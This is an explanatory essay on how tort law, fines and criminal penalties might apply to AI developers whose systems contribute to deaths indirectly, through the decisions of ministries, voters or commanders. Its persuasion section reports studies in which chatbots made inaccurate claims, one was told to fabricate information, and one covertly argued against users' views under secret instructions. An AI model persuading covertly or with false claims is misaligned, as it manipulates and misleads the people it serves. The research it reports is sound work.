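# Penalties for AI Developers Whose Systems Cause Deaths Indirectly

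## Indirect harm, and the ways the law makes a company pay

Liability law for artificial intelligence (AI) determines when a company must pay or face punishment for harm connected with an AI system. Most of its rules come from accidents that injure people directly, such as a car striking a pedestrian. An AI system can also contribute to *indirect harm*, which reaches its victims only through the later decision of someone else, such as a voter, an official or a government. For example, a system might give an official bad advice, and people might die because the official follows it.

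In an invented case, the *ministry example*, a health ministry is deciding whether to end a vaccination programme, and there is a 30% chance that it will. It then consults an AI system, which wrongly advises that the programme can safely end, and the chance rises to 50%. Ending the programme causes 1,000 deaths, a harm of $10 billion at $10 million a death. The *developer* is the company that trained and released the model. The *deployer* is the company or public body that put the model to use in a product or service, perhaps a contractor selling an advice tool to ministries. The *decision-maker* is the ministry, which acted on the output.

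The price per death is a *value of a statistical life*, the sum used to value small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. US regulators use roughly ten million dollars, according to the interviewer in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Weil, a law professor who wants AI companies to face more liability, replied that courts tend to award less, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

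Governments have made decisions like that of the ministry in the example, with press reports in the role of the AI system. In 2013 Japanese media repeatedly reported that girls had fallen ill after vaccination against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, and Japan's health ministry suspended its recommendation of the vaccine. The vaccination rate among girls aged 12 to 16 fell from 70–80% to under 1% within a year, according to *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*. Investigators later found no causal link between the vaccine and the reported illnesses, but the ministry did not resume its recommendation until 2022. The projections in *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan’s current policy* come to about 4,300 additional deaths among women born in fiscal years 2000 to 2003.

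### Direct harm, misuse and the cases in between

When a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian, no human decision comes between the software's error and the death. The harm is direct, and a court can often infer fault from what happened. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argued that if the car ran a red light, that may be enough to establish fault without examining the underlying data. Bad policy advice seldom leaves such clear evidence of fault.

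Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, propose measuring directness by counting "reactions", the steps between the output and the harm that each need a separate decision. The self-driving car needs none, while a list of toxic compounds from a drug-discovery system needs two, since someone has to make the chemical and then release it. The graver the possible harm, the more reactions they require before they clear the system of responsibility. The ministry example has one reaction, the decision to end the programme, so Summers and Coronado would call the AI system directly responsible for the deaths. But the count leaves out who makes the decision. A ministry has its own experts and the authority to refuse, which matters to *legal cause*, the requirement that a cause be close enough to the harm to justify liability.

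Misuse differs from the ministry example because the person using the model intends harm, whereas the ministry's officials mean well and the fault lies in the advice. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a criminal who uses a poorly safeguarded model to build a computer worm. The model does what the criminal wants, and the complaint against the developer is that it failed to guard against such people. Florida's dispute with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concerns alleged misuse. Prosecutors are investigating whether the chatbot advised the suspected gunman in a university shooting on his choice of weapons. OpenAI says ChatGPT only surfaced information already widely available online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman of endangering children* (2026).

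Suicides linked to chatbots fall between direct and indirect harm. A human decision separates the chatbot's output from the death, but the person making it is the one who dies, often in distress that the conversation may have deepened. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 such suits, but this litigation has produced little law so far. In August 2026 the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex reported in *San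 Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Two of the chatbot cases come closer to indirect harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Separate suits over the two deaths are going forward, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death, it did so through her son's decision, which makes the harm fully indirect.

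The other case concerns faulty medical advice. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, cut her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero before her death. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her do it. No court had tested that claim when EconoTimes published *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The case resembles the ministry example, except that Wan was deciding only for herself.

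Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a system's wrong reading of a medical image and harms the patient. The same draft excludes incidents caused by users' own unexpected errors, and a developer could try to argue that the ministry's reliance on bad advice was such an error. When a death meets the definition, the company that provides the system must report it to the authorities, investigate it and take corrective action, but other law determines whether anyone has to pay.

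### The legal instruments

A *tort* is a wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. If the victim has died, the relatives can sue instead, and whoever sues keeps what the court awards. In the ministry example, the families of the dead would sue.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal collision. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff's injury. Proving causation includes showing that the harm would not have happened without the breach, which lawyers call *but-for cause*. The families would need to identify something a careful developer would have done that this one did not, such as testing the system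 on questions of vaccine policy.

Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay by Weil, gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. The neighbour must pay, however good the cage was. The essay argues that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems like keeping tigers or blasting with dynamite. US courts reserve strict liability for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, and whether AI belongs on the list is disputed.

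*Products liability* covers injuries from defective goods. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and the water scalds its owner, the owner can hold the seller liable by proving that the kettle was defective when sold and that the defect caused the burn. The owner does not have to prove that the seller was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this liability, which lawyers often call strict, as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. They add that the few US courts to consider whether software is a product have mostly declined to treat it as one unless it is built into a physical product. The Raine and Wan suits both rest partly on products liability, so they may help settle whether a chatbot is a product.

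A plaintiff who wins a tort case receives *compensatory damages*, money to cover the loss. A driver who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a fence owes the fence's owner $3,000. US courts can also award *punitive damages*, to punish or deter, but they generally require malice or recklessness. Someone who deliberately punches a stranger in the face may owe the stranger the dental bill as compensation and a further sum as punishment.

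A *regulatory fine* does not require a victim. A health inspector can fine a restaurant for a filthy kitchen before any customer falls ill. The agency brings the action and the money goes to the government. The government also pursues *criminal penalties* and keeps any fine. When a drunk driver kills someone, for example, a prosecutor brings the charge and the driver may go to prison. A company cannot be imprisoned, but its executives can be if they committed crimes themselves.

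All of these instruments can apply to one company at once. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He relied on a state law under which anyone who aids or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). In June he added a civil suit under consumer protection law, seeking financial penalties and stronger parental controls. Families in several places are also suing for damages.

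### Why paying for harm might prevent it

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a developer sells a deployer access to its model, both gain. The people who would die if the vaccination programme ended are not party to the sale, and the price does not reflect the risk to them. Weil says in the AXRP interview that liability makes whoever created that outside cost bear it. A driver who must pay for running someone over has a reason to put the phone away and to skip unnecessary trips.

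The basic deterrence argument is that a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the example, the bad advice raises the chance of ending the programme by 20 percentage points, which adds 200 expected deaths, or $2 billion of expected harm. Suppose that before release the developer sees a 1% chance that its system will give a ministry such advice, so the expected harm is $20 million, and that an extra round of testing would remove the flaw for $5 million. A developer that will never have to pay for the deaths saves $5 million by skipping the test, while one that expects to pay in full spends the $5 million to avoid an expected $20 million. If the test cost $50 million, even the second developer would skip it.

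The argument also explains why some writers prefer liability to a ban. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of a railway whose trains start fires. If the railway has to pay for the damage, it may keep running and pass the cost on to its customers. They will accept the cost if the trains are worth more to them than what the fires destroy, and otherwise the railway will close. The government doesn't have to work out in advance whether the trains are worth the damage.

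Making a developer pay for all the harm its systems cause may hold back systems that would do more good than harm, because the developer cannot charge for all of their benefits. For example, the same advice tool might help another ministry save thousands of lives while its developer collects only a modest subscription fee. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this worry, and think it is a stronger objection to strict liability than to negligence.

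For indirect harm, the larger doubt is whether the developer would ever have to pay. The arithmetic works only if the families can win and the developer has the money. Weil, a forceful proponent of the deterrence argument, concedes in the essay that liability is poorly suited to long and complicated chains of causation, and that nobody could bring a tort suit over an AI system's interference in an election. The ministry example is easier than election interference because it has identifiable deaths and a single decision, but it is still much harder than the car at the red light.

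### Compensation, deterrence and retribution

Tort law serves at least three purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Punishment is *retribution* when it is imposed because the wrongdoer deserves it, whatever its effect on future conduct. In an ordinary car accident, one payment can go a fair way toward all three purposes, but in the ministry example a payment can serve one without serving the others.

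Compensation requires only that the families receive the money, so a public fund could provide it. The developer is deterred only if it expects to pay, though the money could go to the treasury instead of the families. Suppose a statute limited the developer's payment to a tenth of the harm and a public fund covered the rest. The families would lose nothing, but the developer's expected bill would fall from $20 million to $2 million, and the $5 million test would no longer be worth buying. Weil similarly argues that the US law capping the liability of nuclear power plants makes sense as a way to compensate victims, but much less sense as a way to prevent catastrophes.

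Retribution depends on blame, so a developer that tested its system thoroughly and still missed the flaw may deserve no punishment, even if 1,000 people died. A developer that knew of the flaw and hid it deserves punishment even if the ministry ignored the advice and nobody died. There would then be no one to compensate, but a fine could still deter developers from hiding flaws, which matters because the next ministry might follow the advice.

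Judging a penalty for indirect deaths therefore requires a stated aim. Two questions remain. Should the developer, the deployer, the ministry that made the decision, or some combination of them be held responsible for such deaths? And do clear penalties make developers behave better?

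## How AI systems influence political decisions that cost lives

The developer in the ministry example is responsible for deaths only if its system influenced the ministry. The example assumes that the system raised the chance of ending the programme by 20 points. In a real case, someone would have to estimate that influence, and the evidence differs depending on how the system was involved. An AI system can persuade voters, advise officials, sort or score the cases that officials act on, analyse intelligence for the military, or contact officials and the public on its own.

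### Persuading voters

AI systems can influence political decisions through voters who discuss a candidate or policy with a chatbot, perhaps one that a campaign has set up to argue for its side. The voters then decide how to vote, and the winners decide what to do in office. If the winners end a vaccination programme, people may die. Researchers have mostly studied the first step, which is how these conversations affect voters' opinions.

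*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. The chats lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

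Much of the models' persuasive effect came from claims that sounded factual. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. The models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

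The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. One form of additional training raised accuracy by about five percentage points with no loss of persuasiveness. A developer may therefore be able to make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, which is relevant to what a careful developer could have done.

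Opinions of candidates seem harder to change than opinions on issues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. It puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choices. In Massachusetts, opinions on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than 10 points when the chatbot discussed it. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

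The researchers had told these chatbots to stick to facts, but the ones arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025). Developers' safeguards do not necessarily prevent such use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests, leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI never refused to argue for their assigned side.

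*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The increase was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. Supplying information changed opinions more than any other approach but raised signing the least, so opinion surveys may be a poor guide to what voters would do.

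In all of these experiments, the researchers ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. In the study, 3,160 registered US voters used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy. The single conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

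Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Most of the others saw only a passing remark. Part of the gap between the open and covert effects may come from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Yet even among people who had an opening for the subject within the previous day, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%.

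The number of voters who have a persuasive conversation matters as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose that one voter in ten had a conversation that moved support by 21 points, always in the same direction. The overall vote would move by 2.1 points, or by about 0.8 points if the effect faded to 40% of its original size by polling day. Even the smaller shift could decide a close referendum on a vaccination programme. In an ordinary election, the winning party would still have to choose to end the programme, and it might have won because of other issues.

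### Advising ministers and officials

The ministry example involves fewer steps. An official asks the system a question, perhaps with some documents attached, and a minister or agency head decides what to do with the answer.

The persuasion experiments neither support nor rule out a 20-point rise in the chance of ending the programme, because they differ from the ministry example in ways that could make the system's influence either larger or smaller. The covert chatbot had little effect partly because its subject seldom came up, whereas an official who asks for advice has already raised the subject and may have nobody arguing the other side. But a ministry has its own experts and may have to defend its decision in public, while a survey participant only has to move a slider. The models in the experiments were also instructed to persuade, whereas the system in the ministry example made a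 mistake.

### Sorting and scoring

Governments also use AI to sort or score large numbers of records, such as contracts or benefit claims. Officials decide what to do with the results, often without time to read the records themselves. If they cut off a service because of a bad score, patients who depended on it may die.

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote an AI tool to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code, Lavingia finished the first version on his second day. The tool used older OpenAI models to judge, from roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract, whether the VA could do without it. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts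 "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend that someone run his code and follow its output.

It is less clear how officials used the list. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total and that its staff reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations and found significant errors in the VA's own lists. At least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

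That overlap of two dozen contracts is weak evidence that the tool influenced the cancellations. If officials had picked 600 of the VA's 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been on the list of 2,000. But reporters could confirm only two dozen, and the real overlap may be much larger. Even a large overlap would not show that the tool caused the cancellations, since the administration was already looking for cuts and might have cancelled the same contracts without it. ProPublica did not trace any death to a cancelled contract.

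### Military and intelligence analysis

In military targeting, an AI system uses satellite images and intelligence records to suggest what to attack. A commander decides, and a mistake can kill people within hours. The path from decision to death is much shorter than in the ministry example, but the evidence about the decision may be secret.

On 28 February 2026, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Lawfare reports at least 175. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the Pentagon was relying on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify its most important targets in Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site.

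Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different account, in which people familiar with the strike blame humans working from outdated information. The two accounts are compatible, because a system that draws on an outdated record can recommend the wrong target without any fault in its software. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military had not adequately updated its record of the site after the site changed. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved.

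It is also unclear what would have happened without Maven. In 2015, before Maven existed, a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, so such errors can happen without AI. Maven might still have made an error more likely, because it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes and may leave less time for checking. More automation might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public maps could flag doubtful sites for human review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

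### Agents that contact officials or the public

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Given a goal and a list of contacts, an agent could write to officials or post messages to the public. Officials would still decide, but they might drop a safety rule if these messages led them to believe the public opposed it. People might then die from the hazard the rule would have reduced.

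The closest documented case is a June 2025 vote in Southern California, where the regional air quality board rejected, 7–5, a plan to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces, which emit nitrogen oxides that damage the lungs. More than 20,000 of the comments opposing the plan came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times report in Government Technology. A human consultant has taken credit, so this is a case of people using AI to lobby rather than an AI agent lobbying by itself.

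According to Planning Magazine, the comments swayed the board. But Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that board members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electricity grid, concerns they could have held without receiving any emails. Two members switching sides would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been decisive, but nobody can tell from the vote count whether the comments had any.

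### From a policy to deaths

Researchers have better methods for the last step, from policy to deaths, because they can compare death rates in places where a policy differed. One prominent estimate covers the effect of the United States' 2025 cuts to aid from its development agency, USAID, but not the effect of any AI system.

In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues estimated how USAID funding had affected deaths between 2001 and 2021, using data from 133 countries and territories that had received different amounts. They then simulated what would happen up to 2030 if the cuts to that funding remained. They projected about 14.1 million additional deaths, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million, including about 4.5 million children under five.

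The result also depends on what governments do next, as the researchers acknowledge in UCLA's account of the study. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), which covers development aid more broadly, projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if aid keeps falling at its current pace and 22.6 million if the cuts are severe.

The *Lancet* range extends about 40% above and below the central estimate. With the same uncertainty in the ministry example, ending the programme would cause 600 to 1,400 deaths. If the advice raised the chance of that decision by 20 percentage points, the advice would account for $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion of expected harm.

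The 20-point increase in the chance of the ministry's decision is much less certain than the number of deaths. If the advice raised the chance by only one point, the expected harm from 1,000 deaths would be $100 million. If the ministry would have made the same decision anyway, the expected harm would be zero. Researchers have measured how conversations with AI change opinions and petition signing, and they can estimate how many deaths a policy causes. But in the documented cases, the AI system's effect on the government's decision is still conjecture.

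## Proving that the AI system made the difference

A court hearing the families' claim would have to decide, even on thin evidence, whether the AI system changed the ministry's decision. Under the but-for test, the families would have to show that the programme would "more likely than not" have continued if the ministry had never received the bad advice, which means a probability above 50%. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court acknowledged that this standard makes some defendants pay for harm they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for harm they did cause.

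### All or nothing

In the ministry example, the chance of ending the programme was 30% before the advice and 50% after it. Imagine 100 ministries in that position. Thirty would end their programmes without the advice, and the advice would lead another 20 to do so. If one of these 50 decisions comes to court and nobody can tell which group it belongs to, the probability that the advice made the difference is (50 − 30)/50, or 40%. The programme would probably have ended anyway, so the families lose and the developer pays nothing, although the advice added 200 expected deaths.

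Now suppose the advice raised the chance from 30% to 65%. The probability that it made the difference is (65 − 30)/65, or about 54%, so the families win and the developer owes the full $10 billion. Because the programme ends 65% of the time, the expected payment is $6.5 billion, although the advice added only $3.5 billion of expected harm.

The families win only if the advice more than doubled the chance of the decision, here to above 60%. English judges call this the "doubles the risk" test and have used it for diseases with several possible causes. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips accepted the arithmetic but said a risk just over double was a "tenuous basis" for finding the actual cause, partly because the underlying data may be unreliable. Data on a ministry's intentions would be less reliable than most medical data, so the families might lose the 54% case too.

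| Chance without the advice | Chance with it | Probability that the advice made the difference | Added expected harm | Expected payment under the all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 40% | $2 billion | $0 |
| 30% | 65% | 54% | $3.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1% | 3% | 67% | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 50% | 95% | 47% | $4.5 billion | $0 |

In the last two rows, the developer is liable only for the advice that adds fewer expected deaths. Advice that raises the chance from 1% to 3% adds 20, while advice that raises it from 50% to 95% adds 450 but creates no liability, because a 50% chance cannot more than double. Developers therefore face the least risk of liability when their systems advise ministries that were already inclined to make the deadly decision.

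The rule also distorts spending on safety. In the 50% case, the developer expects to pay nothing, so it skips a $5 million test that would prevent $20 million of expected harm. In the 65% case, with the same 1% chance that the system will give the bad advice, the expected harm is $35 million but the expected bill is $65 million. A developer that had to pay regardless of how careful it was would buy a $50 million test to avoid that bill, even though the test costs more than the harm it prevents.

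### Paying in proportion

*Proportional liability* means paying for harm in proportion to the probability of having caused it. If there is a 40% probability that its system caused the harm, the developer would owe $4 billion of the $10 billion. It would pay this only when the programme ended, which happens half the time, so its expected payment is $2 billion. This equals the expected harm that the advice added.

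The match does not depend on these numbers. If the advice raises the chance from *p* to *q* and the harm is *H*, the developer owes *H* × (*q* − *p*)/*q* whenever the programme ends. That happens with probability *q*, so the expected payment is *H* × (*q* − *p*). In the 65% case the expected payment is $3.5 billion, and the developer would buy the test if it cost less than $35 million.

The calculation assumes that the advice never leads a ministry to keep a programme it would otherwise have ended. But bad advice might alarm some officials into seeking a second opinion, which persuades them to keep the programme. Suppose this happens in 10 of the 30 ministries that would otherwise have ended theirs. If 50 programmes still end, the advice must have caused 30 of those decisions, so the probability that it made the difference in any one of them is 60%. The families would now recover full damages,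 even though the chance of a programme ending is still 30% without the advice and 50% with it. Under proportional liability, the developer would pay $6 billion in half of cases, or $3 billion on average. That exceeds the $2 billion of net harm because the developer gets no credit for the programmes its advice saved.

The court also needs reasonable estimates of both chances, every family has to sue, and the developer has to be able to pay. If some cases go undetected, the payments in the others would need a multiplier to keep the average payment across all cases correct. However, errors in the estimates do less damage than under the all-or-nothing rule. A court that puts the probability at 49% when it is really 51% would reduce the proportional payment by $200 million, but the all-or-nothing payment by $10 billion.

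Scaling damages to the probability that the system made the difference also has drawbacks. Families who showed a 54% probability would receive $5.4 billion instead of $10 billion. Weak claims would also become worth bringing, because a 2% chance that a system had influenced the ministry would be worth $200 million. The families might therefore sue the maker of every system that the ministry had consulted.

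### When courts relax the proof

Families who sue for negligence must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not merely that its product did, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the developer skipped a safety test, the families must prove that the test would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Suppose the test had an 80% chance of doing so. Even in the 54% case, the probability that the carelessness made the difference falls to about 43%, and the families lose.

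Weil sees this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would exclude a class of plausible claims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for instance, the victim can rarely prove that they would have heeded a warning, so many courts presume it. A court might similarly presume that the ministry would have heeded correct advice, which would help the families a great deal. If correct advice would have cut the chance of ending the programme from 50% to 10%, the probability that the faulty advice made the difference is (50 − 10)/50, or 80%.

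Ramakrishnan also cites Judge Guido Calabresi's ruling in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). If an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In the ministry example, releasing an untested advice tool is careless because a government might act on deadly advice, which is what happened. Ramakrishnan thinks Calabresi's wording may be especially generous to plaintiffs, but finds milder versions throughout negligence law. Juries usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong proof of carelessness can make up for weak proof of causation.

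This leniency is most useful when the evidence on causation is unclear. If a developer had a credible estimate of 40%, it would argue that the evidence is clear and in the developer's favour. The families would then need a rule that allows payment even when the defendant probably did not cause the harm. Courts have created such rules for a few kinds of case.

#### Market share

The best-known American example concerns DES, a drug that women took to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell alleged that her mother's use of DES during pregnancy had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which one had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that she could sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to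 its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. The majority answered that, across all the victims, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Proportional liability for AI developers relies on the same averaging, but over possible outcomes instead of actual victims, because the ministry decides only once.

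*Market-share liability* addresses a different problem from the one in the ministry example. The California court took it as given that DES had injured Sindell, but did not know who made the pills she was exposed to. The families know who made the AI system but cannot prove that it made a difference. Market shares might help if the ministry had consulted several AI systems and kept no record of which one gave the bad advice. Even then, the systems would not share an identical formula, as the DES pills did.

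#### Shares of a risk

British judges have come closer to proportional liability in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Victims often worked for several employers that wrongfully exposed them to asbestos, and doctors cannot tell whose asbestos caused the cancer. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let victims sue any of these employers. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), it held that each employer should pay only for its share of the total risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that since scientists could offer only probabilities, the law should "attribute liability according to probabilities".

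Parliament reversed the second ruling for mesothelioma that same year, making each liable employer responsible for all the damages. In *Sienkiewicz*, Enid Costello's employer had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 to 28.39 in a million, so the probability that its asbestos caused her death was about 15%. The employer would have owed nothing under the ordinary rule and about 15% of the damages under *Barker*, but under the statute it owed all of them.

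The House of Lords kept the exception narrow, with Lord Hoffmann requiring the rival causes to work in the same way, so a smoker with lung cancer could not use the exception to blame asbestos. The judges distinguished an earlier case in which a doctor had given a baby too much oxygen, one of five possible causes of the baby's eye disease. They had also refused to compensate a patient whose doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had reduced his chance of survival, because the same reasoning would have extended to all medical negligence.

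A ministry may end a programme because of bad advice, budget pressure or the minister's own convictions. These causes differ at least as much as asbestos and cigarettes do. The families would have a better argument if the only other possible cause were a consultant's report containing the same error, since both would have influenced the decision by misinforming the same officials.

#### Shares of a harm

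In Germany, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the energy company RWE over the risk that a glacial lake would flood his house. He asked RWE to pay roughly €17,000, or 0.38% of the cost of protection, because it had produced about 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. The first court found no causation because the flood risk would have remained without RWE's emissions, as Ashurst explains.

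The Higher Regional Court of Hamm took a different view in 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025), it reasoned that RWE's emissions met the but-for test because the risk would have been slightly lower without them. To decide whether RWE's small share mattered, the court compared RWE with other emitters instead of with the world total. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reproduces the presiding judge's remark that individual citizens contribute too little to be liable.

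Lliuya still lost, because the court put the chance of floodwater reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. The court therefore never had to examine evidence of how much RWE had contributed to the melting (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Other German courts are free to disagree with its reasoning. In December 2025, 39 Pakistani farmers sued RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials for part of their losses in the 2022 floods, according to ECCHR's *Pakistani farmers take climate justice fight against RWE and Heidelberg Materials* (2026). Arab News reported in *From Pakistan to Europe, climate-hit communities take big polluters to court* that, at about that time, no court had yet ordered a company to pay for harm from its global emissions.

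Even if other courts adopt the Hamm court's reasoning in the RWE case, it may not help the families. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the melting, so RWE certainly caused a small part of it. The ministry's decision, however, was yes or no, so the AI system's advice caused either all 1,000 deaths or none of them. A 40% chance that it caused them all does not mean that it caused 40% of them.

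### Victims known only as a statistic

The families discussed so far knew that their relatives died because the vaccination programme ended, but often nobody would know this. Some people would have died of the disease even if the programme had continued, and their deaths look the same as those caused by ending it. Researchers could project thousands of extra cervical cancer deaths from Japan's suspended vaccine recommendation, but they could not identify which women's deaths would be due to the suspension.

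Suppose 1,500 people die after the programme ends, 500 of whom would have died anyway. The probability that ending the programme caused any one of these deaths is 1,000/1,500, or 67%. Each family also has to prove that the advice caused the decision. In the 54% case, the probability of both is about 36%, so every family loses. If 4,000 people would have died anyway, and ending the programme still caused 1,000 more deaths, the first probability falls to 20%. No family could then prove that the ministry's decision caused its relative's death, let alone that the advice did, even if everyone agreed that the decision caused these 1,000 deaths.

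Proportional liability can still produce the right total. With 1,500 deaths and a 40% chance that the advice made the difference, the probability that it caused any given death is about 27%, so each family's share of $10 million is about $2.7 million. The families receive $4 billion in total, the same as when the victims were known. This preserves deterrence but compensates badly, because 500 families are paid for deaths that neither the ministry nor the developer caused, and the other 1,000 share what is left. A regulator collecting a fine would not have to distinguish between the families.

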